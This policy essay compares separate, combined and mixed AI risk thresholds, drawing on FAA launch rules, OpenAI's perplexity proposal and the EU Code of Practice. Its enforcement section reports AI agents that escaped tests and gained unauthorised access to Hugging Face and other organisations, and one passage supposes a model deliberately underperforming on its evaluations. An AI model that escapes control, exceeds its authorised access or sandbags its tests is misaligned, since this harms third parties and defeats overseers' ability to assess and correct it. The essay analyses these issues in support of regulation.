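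The defences against cyber and biological attacks have little in common either. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep proper logs, none of which would stop a pathogen. Frontier Model Forum points out that a biological attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials, and that many of the protections against such an attack don't involve AI.

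*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons might need to come earlier than the one for cyberattacks, because physical defences against these weapons are often harder, more expensive and slower to develop than software patches.

In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability. Once a closed model crosses a cyber threshold, defenders may therefore have only a few months before a similar capability is available without safeguards. That is enough time for a company to install many patches, but hardly enough for a government to design and build a new system for detecting outbreaks. AISI cautions that its results cover only cyber capability, so the delay in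 biology may be longer or shorter. Either way, each threshold should leave enough time to put in place the defences its particular danger requires.

A supporter of a common measure can reply that if defences against a biological attack are slow, a good estimate would include the additional expected deaths. The biological line would then come earlier without any special rule. Each agency could also use the same unit to estimate the danger it understands and send the result to a coordinator. Specialists can do the measuring even if someone else decides how much risk is acceptable.

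That would work well if the coordinator could check the estimates it received. But suppose the biosecurity agency raises its estimate from 10 deaths to 300 because of a secret intelligence report. The coordinator would see the total rise but might not be allowed to know why, and then it couldn't tell the developer which safeguard to improve. An agency responsible for a separate biological threshold could make a specific demand of the developer directly, even if it had to keep the report secret.

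Collecting more data would not solve this problem, since the data may already exist but be restricted. Governments would have to give more people security clearance or set up joint teams. Both are possible, so this reason for keeping the thresholds separate is practical rather than permanent.

### Who bears the risk

Even if researchers solved all of these problems and knew the exact expected number of deaths from each danger, those numbers would not settle whether a developer may increase one danger because it has reduced another.

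Suppose a single limit of 30 expected deaths a year covers both cyber and biological harm. A developer's model is expected to cause 20 deaths a year through cyberattacks on hospitals and 5 through biology. The developer improves its cyber monitoring, which cuts expected cyber deaths to 5. It then relaxes its biology filters, which had annoyed its scientific customers, and expected biological deaths rise to 20. The total is still 25, so the developer has stayed within the limit. Under separate limits of 22 for cyber and 8 for biology, which also add up to 30, relaxing the filters this way would have exceeded the biology limit.

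A combined threshold lets a developer offset lower cyber risk with higher biological risk. Total expected deaths stay the same, but hospital patients are safer and the people who would be exposed to an outbreak are in more danger. Nobody asked those people, and the patients' gain doesn't compensate them. The developer may not even have to reduce the cyber risk itself. If hospitals improve their own security, expected cyber deaths fall and the developer can take more risk with biology.

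Some industries let an organisation accept a risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues describe this principle, called "globally at least equivalent", and report that it is unclear how far such methods apply to frontier AI.

There is a serious case for allowing the trade. Suppose a different change cuts annual cyber deaths from 20 to 1 but raises annual biological deaths from 5 to 10. The total falls from 25 to 11. A separate biological limit of 8 would block the change, so 14 more people would die each year, which would be hard to justify to their families.

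In practice, the developer can usually avoid this choice. It can keep the better cyber monitoring and leave the biology filters as they are, for a total of 6 deaths. Separate limits push it to do this, while a limit on the total gives it no reason to. The difficult case arises only if the two changes are technically inseparable, and a regulator could require the developer to prove that they are. If the developer did prove it, a defender of strictly separate limits would have to argue that nobody may impose an extra risk on some people to save a larger number of others. People are divided on that principle, and more data won't settle the disagreement.

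The fairness argument also fits awkwardly with separate thresholds for each type of harm, because these categories group harms rather than people. Under a single limit on cyber harm, a developer can still make hospital patients less safe if it makes bank customers safer. Regulators in other industries sometimes address this directly. Koessler and colleagues report that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. For nuclear power, US regulators consider the risk to individuals within a mile of the plant separately from the risk to the population within 50 miles. If the aim is to stop developers from moving risk onto people who get nothing in return, AI regulators should probably set limits for particular groups of people, alongside or instead of limits for each type of harm.

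### Deaths, money, rights and control

Both harms in the example above could at least be measured in deaths. Many AI harms are not deaths, and to add them up, someone has to decide how much of one harm is as bad as a given amount of another.

OpenAI's frameworks imply two different values per death, roughly $20 million and $100 million, and the choice between them can change which of two models counts as worse. Suppose one model causes 5 deaths a year and no financial losses, while another causes $200 million in losses and no deaths. At $20 million per death, the losses are equivalent to 10 deaths, so the second model is worse. At $100 million, they are equivalent to 2 deaths, so the first model is worse. Even if people understood both models perfectly, they would still disagree about which to allow.

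Violations of rights are harder to put on the same scale. Ziosi and colleagues point out that discrimination and other human rights harms are difficult to estimate even in rough, non-numerical terms. Better measurement might reveal how many people a model had unfairly denied a loan, but not how many such refusals are as bad as one death. Some people would reject that comparison, because a right is supposed to protect a person even when others would gain by violating it.

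There is no historical record for estimating how likely loss of control is. Future research might help with that practical problem, but there is also an ethical one. People who could no longer correct or shut down AI systems would have lost something important even if nobody died. A count of deaths would miss this, and any number added to represent it would be a moral judgement.

Regulators do make such judgements when they have to. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators worked out how much benefit to society is needed to outweigh the risk of one death. They took the ratio from aviation, using airline revenues as a stand-in for the benefits, and applied it to shipping. But this ratio is a poor guide for AI, because many of AI's benefits, such as basic scientific discoveries, may never appear in a company's revenue.

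Industries and countries rarely agree on an acceptable level of risk, even when they all measure harm in deaths. Among those that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion, a 100,000-fold difference. Some of the gap may reflect differences in what the activities are worth, but it doesn't suggest that a shared unit would quickly lead to a shared standard.

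One objection is that separate thresholds also imply exchange rates between harms. A regulator that allows up to 10 deaths in one category and up to $1 billion of damage in another has compared the two in some way, even if it never wrote the comparison down. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already make these value judgements implicitly whenever they develop or release a model, and that this is a reason to discuss them openly. Supporters of a common measure add that it would make safety spending more consistent.

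The reply is right that someone has to decide whether the cyber threshold is too lenient compared with the biological one, and that keeping the thresholds separate makes it easy to avoid explaining that decision. But a regulator could compare the harms when it sets the thresholds and still refuse to let a developer offset more of one harm with less of another afterwards, just as a city can limit both air pollution and traffic deaths without letting a factory pollute more because the roads have become safer.

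## The case for one common measure

A regulator who wants to compare different harms needs a common measure. Some supporters of this idea want a *common unit* of harm, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage. Others want a *general capability score*, a single number for how skilled a model is, from which they hope to infer how dangerous it is.

Suppose a developer adds a good filter for biology questions. Expected deaths fall, but the model behind the filter is as skilled as before, so its capability score stays the same.

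### Deaths or dollars

If a regulator expresses cyber and biological risk in the same unit, it can set both limits at the same level. Koessler and colleagues argue that this would make developers spend their safety budgets consistently. Suppose developers set thresholds without estimating the risks, and the cyber threshold allows 2 expected deaths a year while the biological threshold allows 40. A developer whose model is just over the cyber threshold and just under the biological one will work on the smaller danger and ignore one nearly twenty times as large.

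But equal limits don't guarantee that money goes where it saves the most lives. Suppose a developer has reduced both risks to a shared limit of 10 deaths a year. Another $1 million would prevent 0.1 deaths a year if spent on cyber risk, or 2 if spent on biological risk. The developer should spend it on biological risk, even though the two risks are equal, and it needs the estimates rather than the limits to make that decision. Koessler and colleagues concede that companies could spend consistently by using risk estimates alone. They still want limits, partly because companies might otherwise ignore the estimates or decide after seeing them that the risk was acceptable.

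A limit set in deaths or dollars also leaves the developer free to choose its safeguards, which is useful while the technology is changing quickly. But the regulator then has to check whether the developer's risk estimate is sound, and may need to make its own.

Koessler and colleagues have serious doubts about whether anyone can make good estimates yet. Forecasters struggle with rare disasters and with dangers nobody has thought of, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a biological attack into stages, from the initial idea to the release of the weapon, and asking different assessors about each, to make it harder for a company to arrive at a conveniently low number.

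### How US regulators combined three rocket risks

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches in the US, already limits risk in a common unit, the expected number of casualties per launch. Until 2016, it set a separate limit of 30 expected casualties per million launches for each of the three hazards from an expendable rocket (debris, toxic release and blast).

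As the FAA recounts in the Federal Register (2014), it had already proposed a single limit in 2000, of 30 in a million for all three hazards together, but commenters objected that this was too low. The FAA considered a higher combined limit but had no historical data to justify one. It also doubted that it could add the risks together, because the hazards injure people in different ways and analysts made different cautious assumptions about each. They assumed that everyone was indoors for a blast, where windows may shatter, but that some people were outdoors for a toxic cloud. Adding the two results would count some people as being in both places at once. In 2006, the FAA therefore gave each hazard its own limit.

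The FAA illustrated an odd consequence of this with two rockets. One has a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards, or 90 in a million in total, and would be allowed to launch. The other has a debris risk of 31 in a million and no other risk, and would not be allowed to launch, although it is expected to injure about a third as many people.

By 2014, the FAA had more experience to draw on. The US Air Force had conducted over 5,000 launches under a limit of 30 in a million for each hazard, and in 2010 it switched to 100 in a million for all three hazards combined. NASA made a similar change that year. The old limits had also become a nuisance, because every commercial mission to the International Space Station had needed a waiver. For one SpaceX flight in 2012, the estimated debris risk was between 98 and 121 in a million. The FAA approved the flight, largely because the low end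 of that range was below the Air Force's new limit.

The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) adopted the Air Force's combined limit, which it wrote as 1 in 10,000. The agency expected the change to save the industry and the government between $8.3 million and $16.7 million by reducing waivers. US law allows the FAA to regulate launches only as far as safety requires, and the agency saw no grounds for being stricter than the Air Force and NASA. The current rule, eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, still combines the three hazards.

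The FAA could add the hazards because it defined a casualty the same way for each. It counts only injuries of level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (not survivable). A person hit by debris and a person who inhales a toxic gas each count as one casualty if their injuries are that serious. To avoid conflicts between cautious assumptions, the FAA encouraged operators to make realistic assumptions about where people would be. It also argued that any remaining error would be small, since conditions that increase one hazard usually reduce another. Nearly all the risk of the 2012 SpaceX flight came from debris.

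AI regulators could use the FAA's casualty scale to compare attacks that physically injure people, such as a cyberattack on a hospital or the release of a pathogen. The scale would not help them compare injuries with stolen money or a loss of control over AI systems. The FAA counts a serious injury and a death as one casualty each, so regulators would also need to adjust the scale if one danger mostly injures people and another mostly kills them.

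The FAA's evidence would be harder to reproduce for AI. Even the Air Force's 5,000 launches provide little direct evidence about casualties. If every launch had carried the full risk that the old limits allowed, 90 in a million, the expected total would be only 0.45 casualties, so a record of no casualties would be unsurprising even if the true risk were twice as high. Analysts can instead estimate the risk using rocket failures, which are much more common. Before one mission, for instance, the Delta II rocket had failed in 9 of 227 launches. For AI, the closest equivalents would be near misses and small-scale harms, and Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to start collecting data on both.

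Even with good data on failures, accepted methods put that Delta II mission's chance of failure anywhere from under 2% to over 4%. Because of this uncertainty, the FAA decided to express the combined limit with only one significant digit, so an estimate of 149 in a million rounds down to 100 and passes. ACTA, which has built tools for estimating launch risk, objected that this raised the real limit to about 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. It suggested a limit of 9 in 100,000, which would have stopped anything above 95 in a million. The FAA replied that this implied too much precision, which is strange, since 9 in 100,000 also has one significant digit. Uncertainty was a good reason to round the estimates, but the FAA could have done so without favoring operators.

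The FAA also kept some limits separate. On an expendable rocket, each hazard still may not expose any one person to a risk above one in a million, so an operator can't stay within the total by concentrating the danger on a few people near the launch site. Although the FAA merged the hazards, it separated the phases of some flights. Launch and reentry of the same spacecraft used to share one debris limit of 30 in a million, and each phase now has its own limit of 100 in a million for its combined hazards. The FAA treats them as separate events because the operator can check the vehicle in orbit before deciding whether to bring it back. A suborbital flight has only one limit because it comes down within minutes regardless of what the operator decides.

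This suggests that AI regulators could borrow the rule of combining risks that follow from a single decision. Releasing a model exposes the public to its cyber and biological risks at the same time, so those two would share a limit. Training and releasing the model are separate decisions, so each could have its own limit.

### What perplexity measures

OpenAI's November 2026 proposals are about a capability score based on *perplexity*. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen before.

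Suppose a model predicts three tokens in a line of code, one at a time, and gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, the typical probability the model gave a correct token. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

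OpenAI tracks the logarithm of this number. With natural logarithms, a perplexity of 4 becomes 1.39 and a perplexity of 2 becomes 0.69. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disclosed how the company's models score on its internal code. The table below adds the typical probability that each score implies, assuming Pachocki also uses natural logarithms.

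| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model given open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

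These scores describe models after *pretraining*, when a model learns to predict a very large body of data. Pachocki believes that most new abilities originate at this stage and that later techniques mainly draw them out. He also thinks perplexity will stay useful for longer than ordinary benchmarks. Developers had largely exhausted the tests they used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 by the time of GPT-4, and most of today's tests would make little sense for those early models.

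Pachocki worries that AI systems could produce a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, like the one he has just seen in mathematics, and that progress in monitoring probably wouldn't keep up. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to the tools that monitor a model's chain of thought.

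On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal on the company's behalf. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. They would let the limits rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, and wants to use it alongside other evaluations. It also wants every developer to follow the same standards, so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI cites its own pause in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety.

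Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Where to set the first limit may be the hardest of these questions to settle. Pachocki emphasises that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which score. If that is still true, a regulator that knows how much risk it will accept still can't calculate how low a score to allow.

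### Can one score stand in for many dangers?

A single score could be consistent with Astra's uneven ratings, which range from Critical in cybersecurity to below High in self-improvement, because the levels could lie at different points on one scale. For example, models might reach Critical in cybersecurity at a log-perplexity of 0.78 and High in self-improvement only when it falls to 0.70. The idea fails if two models have the same score but very different dangerous abilities, or if the model with the better score is less dangerous.

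OpenAI's own models come close to such a case. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and the shift to models that reason step by step. Pachocki himself accepts that perplexity misses gains from such reasoning. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore have allowed most of that progress, and a developer that reached the limit could keep improving its models by other means.

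The evidence on the other side is mostly that as the perplexity of OpenAI's models fell, they became better at conversation, then reasoning, then mathematics and hacking. But almost everything about AI models has improved over the same years, so perplexity would correlate with nearly any benchmark, whether or not one caused the other. thezvi raises this doubt about the leap in mathematics. A better test would be whether models from the same period with similar perplexity also have similar results in biology and cybersecurity.

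Microsoft has made one such comparison possible. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test data and the same *tokenizer*, the program that divides text into tokens. If the finished models also scored about the same on tests of hacking and virology, that would support Pachocki's view. A good place to start would be Irregular's cyber test, which has already been run on Sol.

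Even a close match might not extend to biology. OpenAI tests its models on code, which is relevant to hacking but much less so to growing a virus. In a footnote to Pachocki's essay, OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-2 and GPT-3's skill at predicting code is a poor guide to their general ability, given what they were trained on. For the same reason, a developer could remove virology papers from a model's training data and make it less useful to a bioterrorist, with little or no effect on its score for code.

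Comparisons between companies are harder still, because most use different tokenizers. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total log-loss of 20. If one model's tokenizer divides the file into 20 tokens and the other's into 25, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8. That gap is about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the recent models that worry Pachocki. Suleyman would instead divide the loss by the file's size in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Developers would also need to agree on test data that none of them had trained on.

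The same problem may affect the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published scores may not correct for this. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI progress, suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts it but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI used little test data.

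Pachocki admits another weakness, which is that nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach. It can't be zero, because some of any text is unpredictable. If the floor is 0.60, a model that improves from 0.70 to 0.65 has eliminated half of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.30, the same improvement eliminates only an eighth. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. Limits set at equal intervals would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

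Defenders of the measure can accept many of these criticisms, because they don't need perplexity to predict how good a model is at virology. Pachocki's main concern is abilities that nobody is testing for. Separate thresholds handle these poorly, because a developer can set a biological threshold, for example, only after someone has thought of the danger and built a test for it. A sharp fall in perplexity would be a warning that a new ability may have appeared, even if nobody yet knew what to look for.

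Comparability between companies also matters less for this purpose. thezvi argues that what matters most at first is how a company's score changes from one model to the next. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who welcomed OpenAI's disclosure, considers perplexity a natural basis for limits in many schemes for slowing AI development. Another METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus, isn't sure it is exactly the right measure but prefers it to training computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently. Perplexity reflects such gains when developers make them in pretraining.

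This is a good case for using perplexity to trigger further testing, much as regulators use compute thresholds to pick out models that need a closer look. If a new model crossed an agreed score, its developer would have to repeat the biological, cyber and other tests and search for abilities that none of them cover. It is a weaker case for approving a model because its score is still above the limit. Judged by perplexity, GPT-5.2 would have needed hardly more scrutiny than GPT-4.

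## The case for both separate tiers and an overall judgement

Separate limits can miss a model that comes close to every limit without breaching any. A limit on total risk would catch that model, but it requires estimates that few developers can make. Under the EU's rule for the most advanced general-purpose models, developers set limits for each risk and must also decide whether the model's risks are acceptable as a whole.

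The rule comes from the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code. The AI Act requires them to assess and mitigate "systemic risks" either way, but gives few details, and the Code offers one way to comply. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company complies with the Act if it follows the Code. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues warn in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

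### From four named risks to an estimate of each

A company that signs the Code must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or more damaging
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
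- harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The European Commission gives discrimination, damage to the environment and concentration of power as examples. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A company could argue that unfair loan decisions don't qualify, because much weaker models make them too. Any risk the company rules out at this stage is also left out of its later overall judgement of the model.

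The company then analyses each remaining risk. It writes scenarios for how the harm could happen, gathers outside information, tests the model, maps the path from the model to the harm, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The Code allows almost any format for the estimate. The company might rate one risk "moderate" and give another a 2 to 5% chance of causing €1 billion in damage. Nobody can add those two results, so an overall judgement of the model may have to be made without a common unit.

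### What makes a risk acceptable

Measure 4.1 of the Code covers the decision itself and requires the company to define measurable *systemic risk tiers* for each risk. The tiers must be based on the model's capabilities, though a company may add other factors, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company also describes the safeguards it will need at each tier, so reaching a tier doesn't automatically prevent a release.

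Measure 4.1 requires a company to always have a tier that its model has not yet reached. OpenAI may no longer have one for Astra, which has reached Critical, the level that corresponds to the highest of OpenAI's three cyber tiers. Unless OpenAI has since added a fourth tier, it seems to fall short of the measure.

If tiers don't suit a particular risk, the company may use another acceptance criterion. For discrimination, it might limit the difference between a model's error rates for different groups of people. This exception doesn't apply to the four risks that the Code names, which include harmful manipulation, so companies need tiers for it. OpenAI has set none, but Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, so the requirement is possible to meet, although it is far from clear that anyone can measure manipulation well.

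Companies must also include a safety margin. Suppose a tier begins at a score of 60% on a cyber test, and a model scores 52%. If the company thinks that better prompting could add 5 points and further training another 5, it should treat the model as scoring 62%, which is within the tier. The margin must also allow for the chance that users get around the safeguards.

Under Measure 4.2, a company may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must first fix the problem. It might add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model, and it must then assess the risks again.

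Measure 4.1 also requires "the overall systemic risk" to be acceptable. The company has to describe in advance how it will decide this, justify its method, and then apply it. The European Commission doesn't prescribe a formula, and the Code's glossary doesn't define "overall systemic risk".

Since each individual risk and the overall risk must be acceptable, the overall judgement can block a model but can't make up for a failure on a single risk. Under the FAA's combined limit, by contrast, a rocket with a high debris risk can launch if its other risks are low. A company that signs the Code can't excuse an unacceptable cyber risk by pointing out that its model is harmless in biology. The mixed approach therefore avoids the fairness objection to a total.

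The price is that a useful model could pass every tier and still be blocked for a reason that the company finds vague.

### A model that stays below every tier

If a company tests a model and finds that it is below the next tier for all four named risks, even with a safety margin, it isn't obvious what an overall judgement could add.

An overall judgement could add a check on how errors accumulate. Suppose the company is 95% confident in each of the four results. If the possible errors are unrelated, the chance that all four results are right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%. That leaves a 19% chance that the model has reached at least one of the tiers. To be 95% confident in all four results together, the company would need to be about 98.7% confident in each. Specialists who set the margin for one risk at a time could easily miss this.

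The errors may also have a common cause. Suppose all four results depend on the assumption that the model didn't deliberately underperform in its tests, and there is a 5% chance that it did. If it did, all four results are wrong.

| | Unrelated errors | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one result is wrong | 19% | 5% |
| Chance that all four are wrong | 0.0006% | 5% |
| Average number of wrong results | 0.2 | 0.2 |

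The biology team and the cyber team would each report 95% confidence in both cases, but the cases call for different responses. If the errors are unrelated, the company needs better evidence on each risk. If they share a cause, it should investigate that cause, and one good test for deliberate underperformance would strengthen all four results. The same reasoning applies if a single monitoring system is the main safeguard against several of the risks.

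A panel could also consider whether one kind of harm might lead to another. The Code lists this "compounding or cascading" effect among the features that companies should look for when they identify risks. The panel might also decide that four risks just below their thresholds are together too much for one model. It would have no agreed number to support that decision, although regulators of chemicals and banks have ways to compute a combined total.

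A company could try to avoid this work by declaring the overall risk acceptable because each individual risk is. That would make the requirement for an overall judgement redundant. Measure 4.1 requires companies to justify how their criteria *ensure* an acceptable overall risk, so a regulator would have good reason to reject that reasoning, though it would have to be willing to argue the point.

### How companies make the judgement

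OpenAI's review before each release is reasonably close to the procedure in the Code, which also requires a safety margin and a written record of the reasons for going ahead. OpenAI's tiers contain no probabilities, so it can't decide by calculation whether to accept the remaining risk.

OpenAI's rule for sandbagging could also help with an overall judgement. A panel could demand a better test, or use a cautious upper estimate, for every result that depends on the model's honesty, as in the example above.

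At Google DeepMind, a model just below every critical capability level might not trigger a safety case review, although the company's newer, lower levels should give some warning in the domains that have them. The Code, however, requires a company to make an overall judgement before placing any covered model on the market, even one that has reached no new tier.

Outsiders will find it hard to compare these practices. Companies must give the Commission their full frameworks but need to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on public scrutiny. This limit matters more for the overall judgement than for the tiers, because readers can compare a test score with a tier but need to see the reasons for a judgement to evaluate it.

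### Similar rules in other laws

The AI Act also takes a mixed approach to high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Under Article 9(5), the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must both be "judged to be acceptable". Like the Code, the article contains no formula for making this judgement. It concerns the risk left after safeguards, whereas the Code's tiers start from what a model can do.

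Article 9(5) is binding law, but companies don't have to follow it yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. For general-purpose models, the explicit requirement for an overall judgement is in the voluntary Code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, so it has not promised to make that judgement.

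California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) takes a different approach. It covers the risk that a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it could escape the control of its developer or user.

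These routes share one minimum level of harm, which makes them easier to compare than OpenAI's High and Critical levels. But California sets no limit on how likely the harm may be. Large developers have to publish how they assess and manage such risks, but no one has to determine that the risks are acceptable, individually or together. The harm must also come from a "single incident", so two unrelated cyberattacks that kill 40 people each fall below the minimum, although one that kills 60 meets it.

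New York's legislature originally set a higher minimum of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage in its RAISE Act. The amended act follows California's definition, which uses a figure of more than 50 people.

Combining California's common floor for severity with the EU's overall judgement could be useful, since each set of rules has only one of the two. If every company that signed the Code had to estimate, for each risk, the probability of an incident with more than 50 victims, a panel would at least be comparing estimates of the same kind. Manipulation and violations of rights would still need separate treatment, because they often cause no death or serious injury.

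### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year after the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect, the European Commission promised not to penalise companies that had signed the Code in good faith but hadn't yet carried out every commitment. That period ended on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

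The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) also lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code and *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious harm and it has made a preliminary finding that the company broke the law.

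The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

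The Commission soon turned its attention to the AI agents that had escaped from tests over the summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesperson warned that the EU could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. A month later, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the AI Office had sent requests to both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

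Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* (2026) reports that the replies arrived on 24 November and that no penalty had followed.

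The requests deal with security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. They don't directly test whether a company has judged its overall risk properly. But KultureGeek also reports that the Commission wants to know how the two companies have changed their risk assessments since the incidents. A good answer would have to cover more than cyber capability, because an agent that breaks out of a test and attacks a real company also raises questions about loss of control.

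First, though, the Commission may have to show that the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research, and the lawyers Constantin cites think the exemption covers testing. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament also see a gap here. A Commission official reads the exemption more narrowly in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On this reading, the Commission won't apply the rules to the test itself, but the Act applies if the model gets out and affects the EU market.

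This is an awkward place to draw the line, because two companies could run equally reckless tests and only the one whose model escaped would be held responsible. Measure 4.2 of the Code is better designed in this respect, because it requires risks to be acceptable before a company proceeds with *development*. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, but it is unclear how far the Commission can enforce that commitment if the Act doesn't extend as far.

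The AI Office is also short of staff. Before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández reported in Agence Europe that 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. A small team can check whether a company has defined tiers for all four risks. Challenging a company's overall judgement will be much harder, because the team would first have to understand all the evidence behind it.

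### Who decides what is acceptable

The most obvious objection to the Code is that companies set their own tiers, so a company that wants to release a model could choose tiers the model is sure to pass and judge the overall risk just as generously. CSET accepts that companies decide how much risk is tolerable, but replies that they must do so in advance, which stops them from changing their minds when a release is at stake. Henry Papadatos makes a similar point in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

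That reply is only partly convincing, because "in advance" can mean as little as two weeks before a company places a model on the market. The company must have approved its framework by then, but it has probably also seen most of the test results. It can also revise an existing framework if it records how and why in a changelog and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days. A company that raised a tier just before a release would leave a clear record, but that record would stop the company only if the AI Office objected.

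The AI Office would have grounds to object. The Code requires tiers to be "appropriate", which its glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and companies must justify their choices. A regulator could also compare frameworks and ask why one company needs strong safeguards at a level of capability that another treats as harmless. These checks are still weaker than a limit set by the regulator. Papadatos would like regulators to eventually define acceptable levels of risk, as they do in aviation, but acknowledges that AI risk management is too immature for them to do this for every risk today.

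The objection is harder to answer for the overall judgement than for the tiers. A tier has to be measurable, so a company that ignores it can be caught, but the method for judging overall risk can be as loose as "our experts will consider all the evidence".

Companies could bind themselves more firmly without a formula for the overall decision. For example, a company could promise to commission an outside review whenever a model comes within a set distance of the next tier for two or more risks. It could also promise to independently test any assumption that supports more than one result. The Code already lets companies use criteria other than tiers for the overall decision, so they could add such promises to their frameworks now. The panel would still have to use its judgement, but the AI Office could check whether the review and the tests had taken place.

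## The case for red lines

Under the Code of Practice, a company can go ahead with a dangerous model if it shows that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. Supporters of red lines want to rule some things out in advance, even if a company argues that its safeguards are sufficient.

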